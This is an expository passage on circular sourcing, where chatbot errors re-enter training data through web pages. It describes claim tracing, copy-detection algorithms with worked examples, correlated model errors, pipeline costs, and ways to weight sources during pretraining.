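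False claims introduced by people or software cause the same confusion. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that Google Scholar then found in 22 papers. When they gave several models the opening of a passage to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase is older than GPT-3, which someone relying on this test alone might have blamed for it. It began when scanning software joined words from neighboring columns in two papers from the 1950s. It then appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The team thinks GPT-3 picked it up from Common Crawl.

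*HALoGEN* (2025) shows that this happens often. The study searched public training corpora for names of software packages that eight models had made up. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the names were already there, for instance as a private module in somebody's project or as a package that no longer exists. Training data was public for only one of the eight models, so the corpora were a best guess at what the others were trained on. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so the models had probably made the meetings up themselves. The older-model test should therefore be more trustworthy for invented events than for names that might already exist somewhere.

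### Where the trail ends

Dates are often missing or wrong, for reasons covered under archives. If the newspaper's template had stamped its article 2019, the newspaper would appear to be the root and the travel site a copy. It is safer to store a date range for each page, from the earliest plausible date to the date of the first archived copy, and to leave the arrow between two pages without a direction when their ranges overlap. This results in fewer wrong roots but leaves more claims without a known root.

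A claim's root can also be unknown because its original source is offline. A reporter who reads the minute book and correctly writes 1884 has published a claim with no earlier trace online, and from the crawl alone it looks just like an invention. Treating "unknown" as "probably made up" would be a serious mistake. When annotators examined samples of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker had failed to verify, they could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in the other to the right source.

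Tracing works worst where it is most needed, when a claim's first source is a private chat, because there is no page to find. If two reporters got the same wrong year from the same chatbot, their articles will appear in the graph as two unconnected roots. Only the older-model test or the chatbot company's own logs could connect them.

A true claim can also have just one human source. If a single reporter attends a council meeting and 40 websites repeat the story, the graph has one root, as it would for a hoax. Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to the record because their first labels had no option for one real source that other pages repeat. A pipeline should likewise keep the number of roots separate from their type. A pipeline that required two roots for every claim would throw out much local news and most original research.

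### What it would cost

Olmo 3's corpus, for example, has 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 237 billion sentences if we assume 25 tokens per sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extraction methods on 6,490 sentences from chatbot answers. The methods produced 73,229 claims in total, or about 2.8 per sentence for each method. At that rate the corpus contains some 660 billion claims, though ordinary web pages probably have fewer facts per sentence than chatbot answers.

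- **Splitting:** Jiao and colleagues paid about $0.09 per 1,000 calls to a cheap model that read 283 tokens and wrote 77. Reading the whole corpus once at that price costs about $1.9 million. Writing out every claim takes far more output, so $5 million to $10 million is more realistic.
- **Matching:** Comparing every pair of claims would take about 2 × 10²³ comparisons, which is out of the question. With an index of compact numerical summaries, at 384 bytes per claim, each claim needs comparing only with its nearest neighbors. The index would fill about 250 terabytes, roughly six times the disk space OLMoTrace uses.
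- **Finding roots:** Claude Opus cost $11.30 per 1,000 claims with five pages each. For all 660 billion claims, that is about $7.5 billion.

Human annotators would be even more expensive. Zhu and colleagues paid an average of $0.20 per sentence. At that rate, annotating this corpus would cost $47 billion. Their graduate students spent about six minutes on each sentence, so they earned roughly $2 an hour.

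A large developer can afford to split text into claims, but not to find the root of every claim. It makes sense to run the cheap steps first and save the strong model for a few claims. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system built this way, which checks chatbot answers against scientific papers. The system extracts the papers' claims once, in advance, and uses quick similarity scores for filtering and removing duplicates, where small differences in meaning matter less.

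A claim is worth checking for circular sourcing if it is specific (a date, number, name or quotation) and its earliest known copy is from after November 2022 although it concerns something much older. For example, a nineteenth-century founding date that nobody mentioned online until 2024 is suspicious. Repeated claims matter more, because a model is less likely to learn a claim that appears on only one page. Claims that conflict with another value in the corpus should be checked first, but conflict can't be a requirement, since the band's correct year isn't online at all.

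If these filters left one claim in 100,000, Claude Opus could search for the earliest sources of all 6.6 million remaining claims for about $75,000. The date filter would also make splitting cheaper, because only pages first seen after November 2022 would need to be split. The pipeline could search older pages for the band's name. At OLMoTrace's speed, 6.6 million searches would take one machine just under a year, or ten machines five weeks.

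The filters would miss invented details about recent events, such as a quotation from a 2025 council meeting, because even true details about those events could not appear in older records.

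## Working out which sources copied from which

Most web pages don't name their sources, so citations can reveal only some of the copying. A method from database research looks for copying by checking which mistakes two sources share. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare it to the way teachers catch copying in a multiple-choice quiz. Two students who give the same unusual wrong answers probably didn't work alone, whereas shared right answers may only mean that both studied.

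The same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Integrating Conflicting Data* turned this idea into an algorithm for truth discovery, the task of deciding which of several conflicting values is true. The algorithm works on tables in which each source, such as a website, gives at most one value for each item, such as the capital of a state.

### The score for one shared value

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, explain how to score a single match. Suppose sources S₁ and S₂ give the same value for an item, and the question is whether S₁ copies from S₂. The score depends on these quantities:

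- **P** is the probability that the shared value is true.
- **A₁** and **A₂** are the accuracies of the two sources, meaning the share of their values that are true.
- **n** is the number of false values the item could have. The method assumes that they are all equally likely.
- **s** is the copying rate, the probability that a copier copies a given item instead of finding the value independently.

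If the sources are independent, they are both right with probability A₁A₂. They are both wrong with probability (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂), and they then pick the same false value one time in n. The probability of the match is therefore

U = P·A₁·A₂ + (1 − P)·(1 − A₁)·(1 − A₂)/n

If S₁ copied the item, the two values match automatically, so only S₂ has to have come up with the value:

Q = P·A₂ + (1 − P)·(1 − A₂)

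A copier copies the item with probability s and otherwise works independently, so the match has probability sQ + (1 − s)U if S₁ is a copier. Dividing this by U and taking the logarithm gives the score:

C = ln(1 − s + s·Q/U)

In the paper's example, two poor sources both give "Atlantic" as the capital of New Jersey, when the capital is Trenton. "Atlantic" has a 0.01 probability of being true, and each source has an accuracy of 0.2. There are 50 possible false values, and the copying rate is 0.8.

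U = 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8/50 = 0.013072

Q = 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.794

C = ln(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.794/0.013072) = 3.89

So the match is about 49 times as likely if S₁ is a copier. If the two sources disagree about an item, S₁ can't have copied it, and the score is ln(1 − s), or −1.61. The table applies the formula to other cases with the same n and s.

| What the two sources have in common | P | Both accuracies | Score | Likelihood ratio for copying |
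|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false value | 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.89 | 49 |
| A false value | 0.01 | 0.9 | 2.36 | 11 |
| A false value | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| A true value | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 5 |
| A true value | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Nothing, because they disagree | – | – | −1.61 | 0.2 |

The total score for a pair of sources is the sum of its scores on individual items. The two poor sources share three false capitals and one true one and disagree on a fifth capital, for a total of 11.58. With a 10% prior chance of copying in each direction, the probability that they are independent falls from 80% to 0.004%. Two sources with 99% accuracy that share four true capitals score only 0.04, and their probability of independence falls only from 80% to 79%.

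In the third row, two very reliable sources agree on a value that is 99% likely to be false, yet the formula finds little evidence of copying. Such sources seldom make mistakes, so the remaining 1% chance that the value is true carries a lot of weight. If that chance were 0.01%, the score would be about 4.4. This limits the method's use for finding circular sourcing, because it can connect two good newspapers through a chatbot's mistake only if it already gives the claim almost no chance of being true.

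### Finding the truth and the copiers together

To find copiers, the algorithm needs to know which values are false, and to find the false values it needs to know whose votes to discount. Dong and colleagues solve this by starting with guesses and improving them in rounds:

1. Give every source the same accuracy and every value the same probability of being true.
2. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
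3. Add up the votes for each value, giving accurate sources more weight and copiers less.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies stop changing.

A source with accuracy A has a vote of ln(nA/(1 − A)). The algorithm counts the sources for a value one at a time and multiplies each vote by the probability that the source didn't copy the value from any source already counted. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, call this the "independent fraction" of the vote. With a copying rate of 0.8 and near-certain copying, the first of three linked sources counts as a full vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04, for a total of 1.24 votes instead of three.

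In the original paper's main example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is always right. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, and source 5 adds an error.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
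| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A plain majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, because source 3 and its copiers outvote the other sources by at least three to two. A simple version of the algorithm, which treats all sources as equally accurate, initially flags sources 1 and 2 as linked too, with a probability of 87%, because they agree on three items. But discounting the other three sources' votes gives the right answers for Dewitt and Halevy. The values that sources 1 and 2 share then look true, so the probability of a link between them drops to 18%. Only the answer for Carey is still wrong, with 1.25 votes for BEA against one each for UC Irvine and AT&T.

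The full version also estimates accuracy, and this corrects the last error in round 4:

| Round | Accuracy of sources 1 to 5 | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.46, 0.55, 0.55, 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.52, 0.53, 0.53, 0.37 | 2.12 | 1.47 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.79, 0.57, 0.48, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.51 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
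| 11 | 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40, 0.21 | 4.73 | 2.08 | 1.47 |

The last three columns are the weighted votes for Carey's employer. By round 11 the estimated accuracies are close to the real ones, which are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The algorithm has to start looking for copying in the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the first vote, its errors count as true, and its copiers then seem to share only true values with it. The full version isn't guaranteed to settle on one answer, so it stops if it starts switching between two.

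### Gains and running times

Dong and colleagues tested the algorithm on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. The average book had 19 listings and four different author lists. The team checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 0.2 seconds |
| Accuracy only | 79% | 1.1 seconds |
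| Copying only | 83% | 28 seconds |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% | 186 seconds |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89% | 198 seconds |

With 100 books, the gap between 79% and 83% is only four books. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, criticize the field for relying on such small samples, and find no consistent winner among 12 algorithms. More convincing evidence comes from the 143 books on which majority voting and the version with accuracy and copying disagreed. When the team looked these up, that version was right on 119 and majority voting on 15.

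The bookstores that others copied most weren't especially reliable. A majority vote among the ten most-copied stores got only 58% of the author lists right.

In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain majority vote. A source with many copies wins votes, so it looks accurate, and its copies then get extra weight too.

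The team also tried to fool the algorithm by planting a false value among 25 honest sources, only five of which were independent. A thousand exact copies of one planted source didn't fool it. Four planted sources did when the first was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its values and filled in the rest at random. Planting five false values this way took more than 700 sources. A few good websites that repeat one chatbot mistake are more like those four sources than the exact copies.

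The original algorithm compares every pair of sources on every item they share, in every round. Li and colleagues made it much faster with an index of the values that at least two sources share, ordered from most to least suspicious. Their program skips pairs that share no values, or only a few that are probably true. It stops comparing a pair once the evidence is clear, and in later rounds it updates only what has changed.

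| Data | Sources | Items | Comparing all pairs | With the index and shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science books | 894 | 2,528 | 321 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| All books | 3,182 | 147,431 | 3.2 hours | 8 seconds |
| Stock data, one day | 55 | 16,000 | 306 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Stock data, two weeks | 55 | 160,000 | 57 minutes | 127 seconds |

On the two smaller datasets, the only ones on which the team measured accuracy, the faster version was as accurate as the original.

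The web is much larger. Ten million sites would make 50 trillion pairs. The index would skip most of them, but many of the remaining pairs would share too few facts to judge whether one site copied from the other. Even among bookstores selling the same kind of book, fewer than 1% of pairs had ten titles in common.

### When the common source is a chatbot

Suppose a newspaper and a travel site independently ask the same chatbot for several dates and publish the same wrong ones. The algorithm will mistakenly treat one page as a copy of the other, but it will be right to discount their votes, because the two pages share a source and should count as about one vote together. Dong and colleagues tested a similar situation by removing the accurate sources that many others had copied, leaving the algorithm with only the copies. With at least 50 sources, its precision didn't change.

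This works only if the two sites share enough errors. For two sites with 90% accuracy, one shared false value scores 2.36, and two disagreements elsewhere cancel it. The method should therefore be better at catching sites that take whole articles from a model than at catching a reporter who takes a single date from a chatbot and looks up everything else.

The formula also assumes that two independent sources rarely make the same mistake, but language models often do, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they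 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some newer results are higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

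Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They judged what each model accepted with classifiers that read its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type it rose slightly. They explain this with a formula for the probability that two models accept the same false claim:

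p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 25% of false claims, they jointly accept 13% when ρ is 0.36 and 11% when it is 0.26. Even with no correlation, they jointly accept about 6%.

These tests probably overstate how often chatbots invent the same date, because multiple-choice and true-or-false questions leave few ways to be wrong. The evidence from open-ended answers is mixed. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of generated code in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of other inventions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*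 (2026) found that a strong association can lead different model families to the same wrong answer, mostly on subjects such as education, awards and offices held. But all eight model settings it tested failed on only 10 of its 2,925 questions.

The chance of a shared error is probably high when one wrong answer is much more plausible than the others, and low when the model is picking an arbitrary day. Dong and colleagues allow for uneven errors by replacing 1/n with the probability that two wrong sources give the same value. If 70% of wrong answers are 1934 and three other years get 10% each, that probability is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. In the New Jersey example, raising this probability from 2% to 60% lowers the score from 3.89 to 0.63. The match is then only about twice as likely if one source copied from the other as if they were independent.

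This correction stops the algorithm from wrongly marking one page as a copy of the other, but it introduces another mistake. The algorithm now treats the match as a coincidence between independent sources, even though both pages took the year from chatbots with the same bias. Both pages therefore keep most of their votes, and although each vote counts for somewhat less once wrong answers are known to cluster, the algorithm still adds the votes as independent evidence.

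A better approach would be to add the chatbot as a hidden source. A curator could get the chatbot's answer by asking an older model, as in the test described earlier, and treat every page with the same answer as a possible copy. In the bridge example, nine pages give the wrong year, 1934, and three give 1932. If each of the nine has an 80% chance of having taken its year from a chatbot, together they count as 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 votes. The chatbot's guess isn't evidence, so it gets no vote. The three pages that give 1932 still count as three votes, so the curator would choose 1932.

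This approach has no known published test. The 80% is made up, and nobody has measured the real figure. Models that tend to make the same mistakes would have to count as one hidden source. The curator would also need to check older records first, as with the older-model test.

### True claims, long chains and ordinary prose

Copying from a good source is very hard to detect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work well in this case. The three pages that give 1932 all took it from the city archive and should count as one source, but the algorithm treats them as three accurate sites that agree. It can still choose the right year, but its vote total can't be used as a count of independent confirmations.

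The algorithm fails worse when every source gives the same false value. In the invented example of the Tarnholm Brass Band, all four pages say the band was founded in 1871, and the correct year, 1884, isn't online. The algorithm therefore gives 1871 a high probability, and because sources can agree on a true value without copying, it finds little reason to suspect copying. It can recognize a false value only if another source gives a different one, or if it has already found the pages' sites unreliable on other items.

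Indirect copying causes less trouble. If a blog copies a newspaper and a quiz site copies the blog, all three share the newspaper's errors, and the algorithm links every pair. It then discounts the quiz site twice, so the group gets 1.24 votes instead of the correct 1.4. Dong and colleagues also simulated chains of copying, which made no difference to precision when there were at least 50 sources. But when the algorithm finds a group of related sources, it may not identify which one came first.

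Accuracy and timing can help show which site copied from the other. If a site is much less accurate on the items it shares with another site than on the rest, it probably copied the shared ones. Berti-Equille and colleagues also suggest looking for sources that make the same unusual updates within a short period. A developer could try this by crawling the same pages repeatedly. They warn that timing can make a slow but independent source look like a copier, and can also hide a copier that rarely updates.

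The biggest obstacle to using the method on a training corpus is that it needs a table of claims, already matched to the items they describe and with values in the same format. For ordinary prose, software must first build that table by extracting and matching the claims, and its errors can look like copying. If a language model misreads the year on two pages in the same way, the table will contain a shared false value that neither page published.

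Many items also have more than one correct value. If one page gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Honolulu and another gives it as Hawaii, both are correct, but a simple table would record a disagreement and lower the score for copying. The method therefore works best for facts with a standard form, such as founding years, birth dates and product specifications.

Plagiarism software works directly on prose, but like deduplication it misses reworded claims. It also gives a shared true sentence as much weight as a shared false one.

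### Copy detection and pretraining corpora

No published application of this method to a pretraining corpus is known. The closest work found, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025), uses agreement for the opposite purpose. Alrashed and Orabona combined existing web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and kept only documents that appeared, in identical or near-identical form, in two or more of them. The paper treats each dataset builder's decision to keep a document as an independent vote for its quality.

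The filter reduced 178 billion tokens of deduplicated Arabic text to 54 billion. Models trained on the filtered text had an average benchmark score 4.5% higher than models trained on the best single dataset. In Turkish, the improvement was 5.5%.

But some of the votes aren't independent. Two of the datasets, C4 and CulturaX, share more than nine billion tokens of near-identical Arabic text, and CulturaX draws partly on a multilingual version of C4. When a page appears in both, one team may have inherited the other's choice to include it. The filter could also favor widely republished text, which has more chances to end up in several datasets. The paper measures benchmark scores and doesn't check whether the selected documents are more accurate.

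## Giving sources different weight in training

Detectors, claim tracing and copy detection all produce suspicions, some of which will be wrong. A developer who acts on them risks teaching the model a false claim or keeping a true one from it. The developer's policy determines which mistake is more likely and how much harm it does.

### Five ways to treat a suspect claim

The journalist's article about the bridge contains thirty facts from the city archive and an opening year that may have come from a chatbot. The developer has at least five options for handling it.

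| Policy | If the year came from a chatbot | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | The wrong year goes, along with thirty true facts | The corpus loses 31 true facts |
| Remove the sentence | Only the wrong year goes | The corpus loses one true fact, perhaps its only copy |
| Limit the copies per root | The wrong year stays but appears less often | The model sees a true fact less often |
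| Sample the domain less often | The wrong year appears a little less often | The model sees everything on the site less often |
| Keep the text and label its source | The model may still learn the wrong year | The corpus loses nothing, but the model may discount a true fact |

Quality filters already drop whole pages, which suits sites that publish only chatbot text. Dropping the bridge article would also remove thirty true facts, so it is worthwhile only if the one false year does more harm than those facts do good. Removing just the sentence with the false year is more precise, but the article may repeat the year in another form, such as a headline saying the bridge turns 90. A milder option is to keep the sentence but exclude the year's tokens from the loss, so that the model reads the year as context but isn't trained to produce it.

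A limit on copies per root works only as well as the pipeline can trace pages to their roots. Suppose nine pages give the year as 1934 and three give 1932. If the pipeline finds that the nine share a root and allows three copies per root, the two years appear equally often. If the nine took 1934 from private chats and look unrelated, the limit changes nothing. A low limit also keeps models from learning true news, because much of it has a single root and models need repetition to learn a fact. In the earlier experiment with invented facts, accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures, so three copies of each wire story would teach a model very little. A limit in the hundreds, or one that applies only to suspicious claims, would do less harm.

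Sampling a domain less often changes the ratio of correct to incorrect pages only if the two kinds are on different sites. If three of twelve pages are correct and all twelve are on small sites, halving the sampling rate for small sites leaves the correct share at 25%. Machine-written text and local history are both more common on poorly connected sites, so sampling those sites less often reduces both.

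### Labels that speed up training

Labeling is the only one of the five policies that keeps all the text and gives it full weight. Researchers have tested it in pretraining, mostly to save computing time.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) provided early support using invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described people the models were supposed to learn about, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The rest drew on a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. Including this text reduced what the models learned about the first group by up to a factor of 20. When a special token marked the start of every biography in the first group, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared when each fact appeared 300 times. The models were given no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a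 domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose on real pages.

The clutter in this experiment was useless rather than false, because no biography contradicted another. When the clutter instead repeated a few facts many times, it did not harm the model's learning of the useful biographies. So a false claim repeated on thousands of pages probably won't crowd out unrelated knowledge, and the damage should be limited to what the model learns about the claim's subject.

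In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a method called MeCo on real web text. MeCo puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so the finished model works without it. The loss covers only the document, so the model never has to predict the label. MeCo improved average benchmark scores at all four sizes tested, which were 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. After 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. The team had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

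In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with full page addresses. After 60 billion tokens, it performed as well as a model given 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, it scored 46.9, nearly a tie with the 46.7 for ordinary training. Labels for quality or topic didn't help, and adding a quality label to the address eliminated the gain. When they tried MeCo, it did no better than ordinary training, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

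A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the quality and topic labels had simply been too coarse.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine benchmarks | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | No saving |
| Quality, at least ten times finer | 47.3 | 60 billion |
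| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | No saving |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 80 billion |

Labeling pages with both their address and a fine-grained quality score helped early in training, but the final model was about as good as one trained without labels. The quality score is also only a classifier's rating of how educational a page seems, so it doesn't measure whether the page's facts are right.

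Faster training doesn't show that a model resists false claims. Most of these benchmarks test reasoning and common knowledge, and a model could do better on all of them while still learning false details from the corpus, such as the wrong years for bridges. Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But ordinary training on 50% more data reached 37.8, and so did stricter data selection. These results come from single runs on at most 1,000 questions, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

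Labeling training documents with their web addresses leaves a model with a lasting association between an address and a kind of answer. Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% on a commonsense test when the address of a trivia site came before the questions, and 53.6% when the address was that of the message board 4chan. Scrambled addresses also worked as training labels, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents by site and don't need to convey a site's reputation.

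### Whether a model learns whom to trust

Labels would help against false claims if a model learned from the corpus which sources are usually right and gave those sources more weight on subjects it couldn't check. Two fine-tuning experiments suggest that models can do this to some extent.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, attributed to two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version, showing which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It repeated TechNews's version 60% of the time when the outlets had been equally reliable, 92% of the time when TechNews had been right about 75% of the 40, and almost always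 when TechNews had been right about at least 90%.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied how a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They used random strings as the names of two sources and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements from both, together with questions and answers that agreed with one source and contradicted the other. They then trained it on new statements without questions. The model absorbed more from the source that had been right before, though it also partly absorbed statements from the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. On one test, the model learned more from a source it had not seen before than from the reliable one,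 which the team couldn't explain.

Both experiments gave the model reliable evidence about which sources were right, but circular sourcing corrupts that evidence. In training, a source looks reliable if its statements help predict other documents. A site that repeats a chatbot's date of 1934 for the bridge agrees with eight other pages, while a local historian who gives 1932 agrees with only two. If this happens often enough, a model could learn to trust the sites that repeat popular mistakes.

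In the experiments with fabricated documents, Slocum and colleagues found that naming respected institutions made almost no difference to what a model learned. This is compatible with the other results, because nothing in the documents showed that one institution was more accurate than another. Every false document also began with the same marker, which the ordinary web pages in the mixture lacked. More worryingly, the model still gave the false answers in conversations without the marker, so labeling a claim doesn't stop a model from repeating it where the label is absent.

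Labels can also cause problems after pretraining. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studied agents that search for evidence and give a verdict on a claim. Changing only the trust label on a source could change the verdict. Standard reinforcement learning made this worse in a model with 8 billion parameters, although labels were not part of the reward. The paper argues that a label should affect how confident the agent is and whether it keeps searching, but not its verdict.

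Repetition can override a model's preference for better sources, so labels alone are unlikely to be enough. Schuster and colleagues also describe a fine-tuning method that teaches models to ignore repetition in the prompt. This might help chatbots that search the web, but it doesn't address repetition in the data a model has already trained on.

### Counting roots instead of pages

A more direct approach would be to count each independent root once, however many pages repeat it. The following rule is a proposal, and no published test of it on a pretraining corpus is known. It applies Bayes' rule in logarithms:

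log odds after = log odds before + Σᵢ log LRᵢ

The sum runs over only the independent roots, so copies add nothing to it. LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of root i. Suppose again that a claim starts at a probability of 10% and that an ordinary human source has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | 400 pages, one root | 3 pages, three roots |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every page | Practically 100% | 88% |
| Counting roots | 31% | 88% |
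| Counting roots, if the single root is a chatbot's guess | 10% | – |

Counting pages makes the widely repeated claim look certain. Counting roots makes the claim on three pages far more credible.

It will rarely be certain that three roots are separate. Under the earlier calculation for possible copying, a 50% chance that the three pages faithfully repeat one hidden source lowers the probability that the claim is true from 88% to 41%. So the pipeline should store the uncertainty about independence along with the number of roots.

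The developer still has to turn a probability into training weights. In the bridge example, the three pages with 1932 share one root, the city archive, and the nine with 1934 share a chatbot's guess. Give the archive a ratio of 4, which is surely too low, and the guess a ratio of 1. If 1932 and 1934 are the only candidates and were equally likely at first, 1932 now has a probability of 80%. The developer could then give the year on each 1934 page one-twelfth of the usual weight in the loss:

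−3 log p − (9/12) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 3/3.75, or 80%, compared with 25% when every page counts fully. All other facts on the nine pages keep their normal weight.

The closest existing system, described in *MIRAGE* (2026), works on search results rather than training text. It protects long chatbot answers from misinformation in the documents they draw on. It gives a claim with n supporters log(1 + n) points and adds half of a trust score for the domain, which runs from 0.20 to 0.90. Trust can therefore shift the total by at most 0.35. According to the paper, that is less than the 0.69 points for one more independent supporter, so trust can't outweigh agreement. This holds for the first supporter, but the second adds only 0.41 points and the third only 0.29, so a highly trusted domain can outweigh the third. Compared with simple addition, these diminishing returns do limit the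 damage when supposedly independent supporters turn out to be copies.

A developer could restrict root counting to facts on which pages disagree, which software can find fairly well. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each claim with each document separately, and it was 93% accurate at recognizing whether a set of documents contained a conflict. They cite an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions turn up contradictory evidence even when the question is clear. But they measure how serious a conflict is by counting documents. For 1934, that would give three pages against nine, while counting roots would give one against one. Comparing pages also misses false claims that no page contradicts, such as the invented founding year of the Tarnholm band.

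### Arguments against rating sources

Counting roots still requires a likelihood ratio for each root. The easiest way to get one is to rate the outlet, but this carries the raters' biases into the model. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, measures credibility with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings but calls them contested and Anglophone-centric. Larry Sanger's complaint about Wikipedia's perennial sources list applies even more strongly to training, because Wikipedia's editors argue about their ratings in public, whereas a chatbot's users can't see which outlets the developer gave less weight.

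Developers could reduce this bias by rating outlets on errors that anyone can check, such as dates and names that differ from official records, and by publishing the results. They could also keep the effect of ratings small. In the example with a 10% starting probability, doubling a single source's ratio from 4 to 8 raises the probability from 31% to 47%, while keeping that ratio at 4 and adding a second independent source with the same ratio raises it to 64%. Some bias would remain, because someone must still choose which errors to count.

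Ratings also penalize small languages and thinly covered subjects. Few raters read Greenlandic, and nobody may ever have discussed the reliability of a particular village newspaper. If a pipeline treats unrated outlets as unreliable, or requires several independent original sources for every claim, it will delete most of what the corpus contains in these languages and on these subjects.

The rule doesn't require this. An unrated outlet can get the average ratio for similar outlets, and one root is often enough. The starting probability of 10% suits a surprising claim, but a local paper's report of when a concert took place might start at 80%, and one source with a ratio of 4 would bring it to 94%. In some small languages, though, uncorrected machine translation makes up much of the text, so a loose filter lets errors in and a strict one may leave almost nothing. Paying speakers of the language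 to check samples would probably help more than any general rating.

For circular sourcing, the most serious objection to weighting sources is that good outlets make mistakes too. A rating averages everything an outlet publishes, and the same newspaper may be excellent on court cases and careless about animals. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues, who tested models' trust in real news sites, consider this variation from claim to claim a core limitation of global source ratings. Ahdritz and Kleiman, who built a test of models' media literacy, also call a source's trustworthiness subjective and context-dependent.

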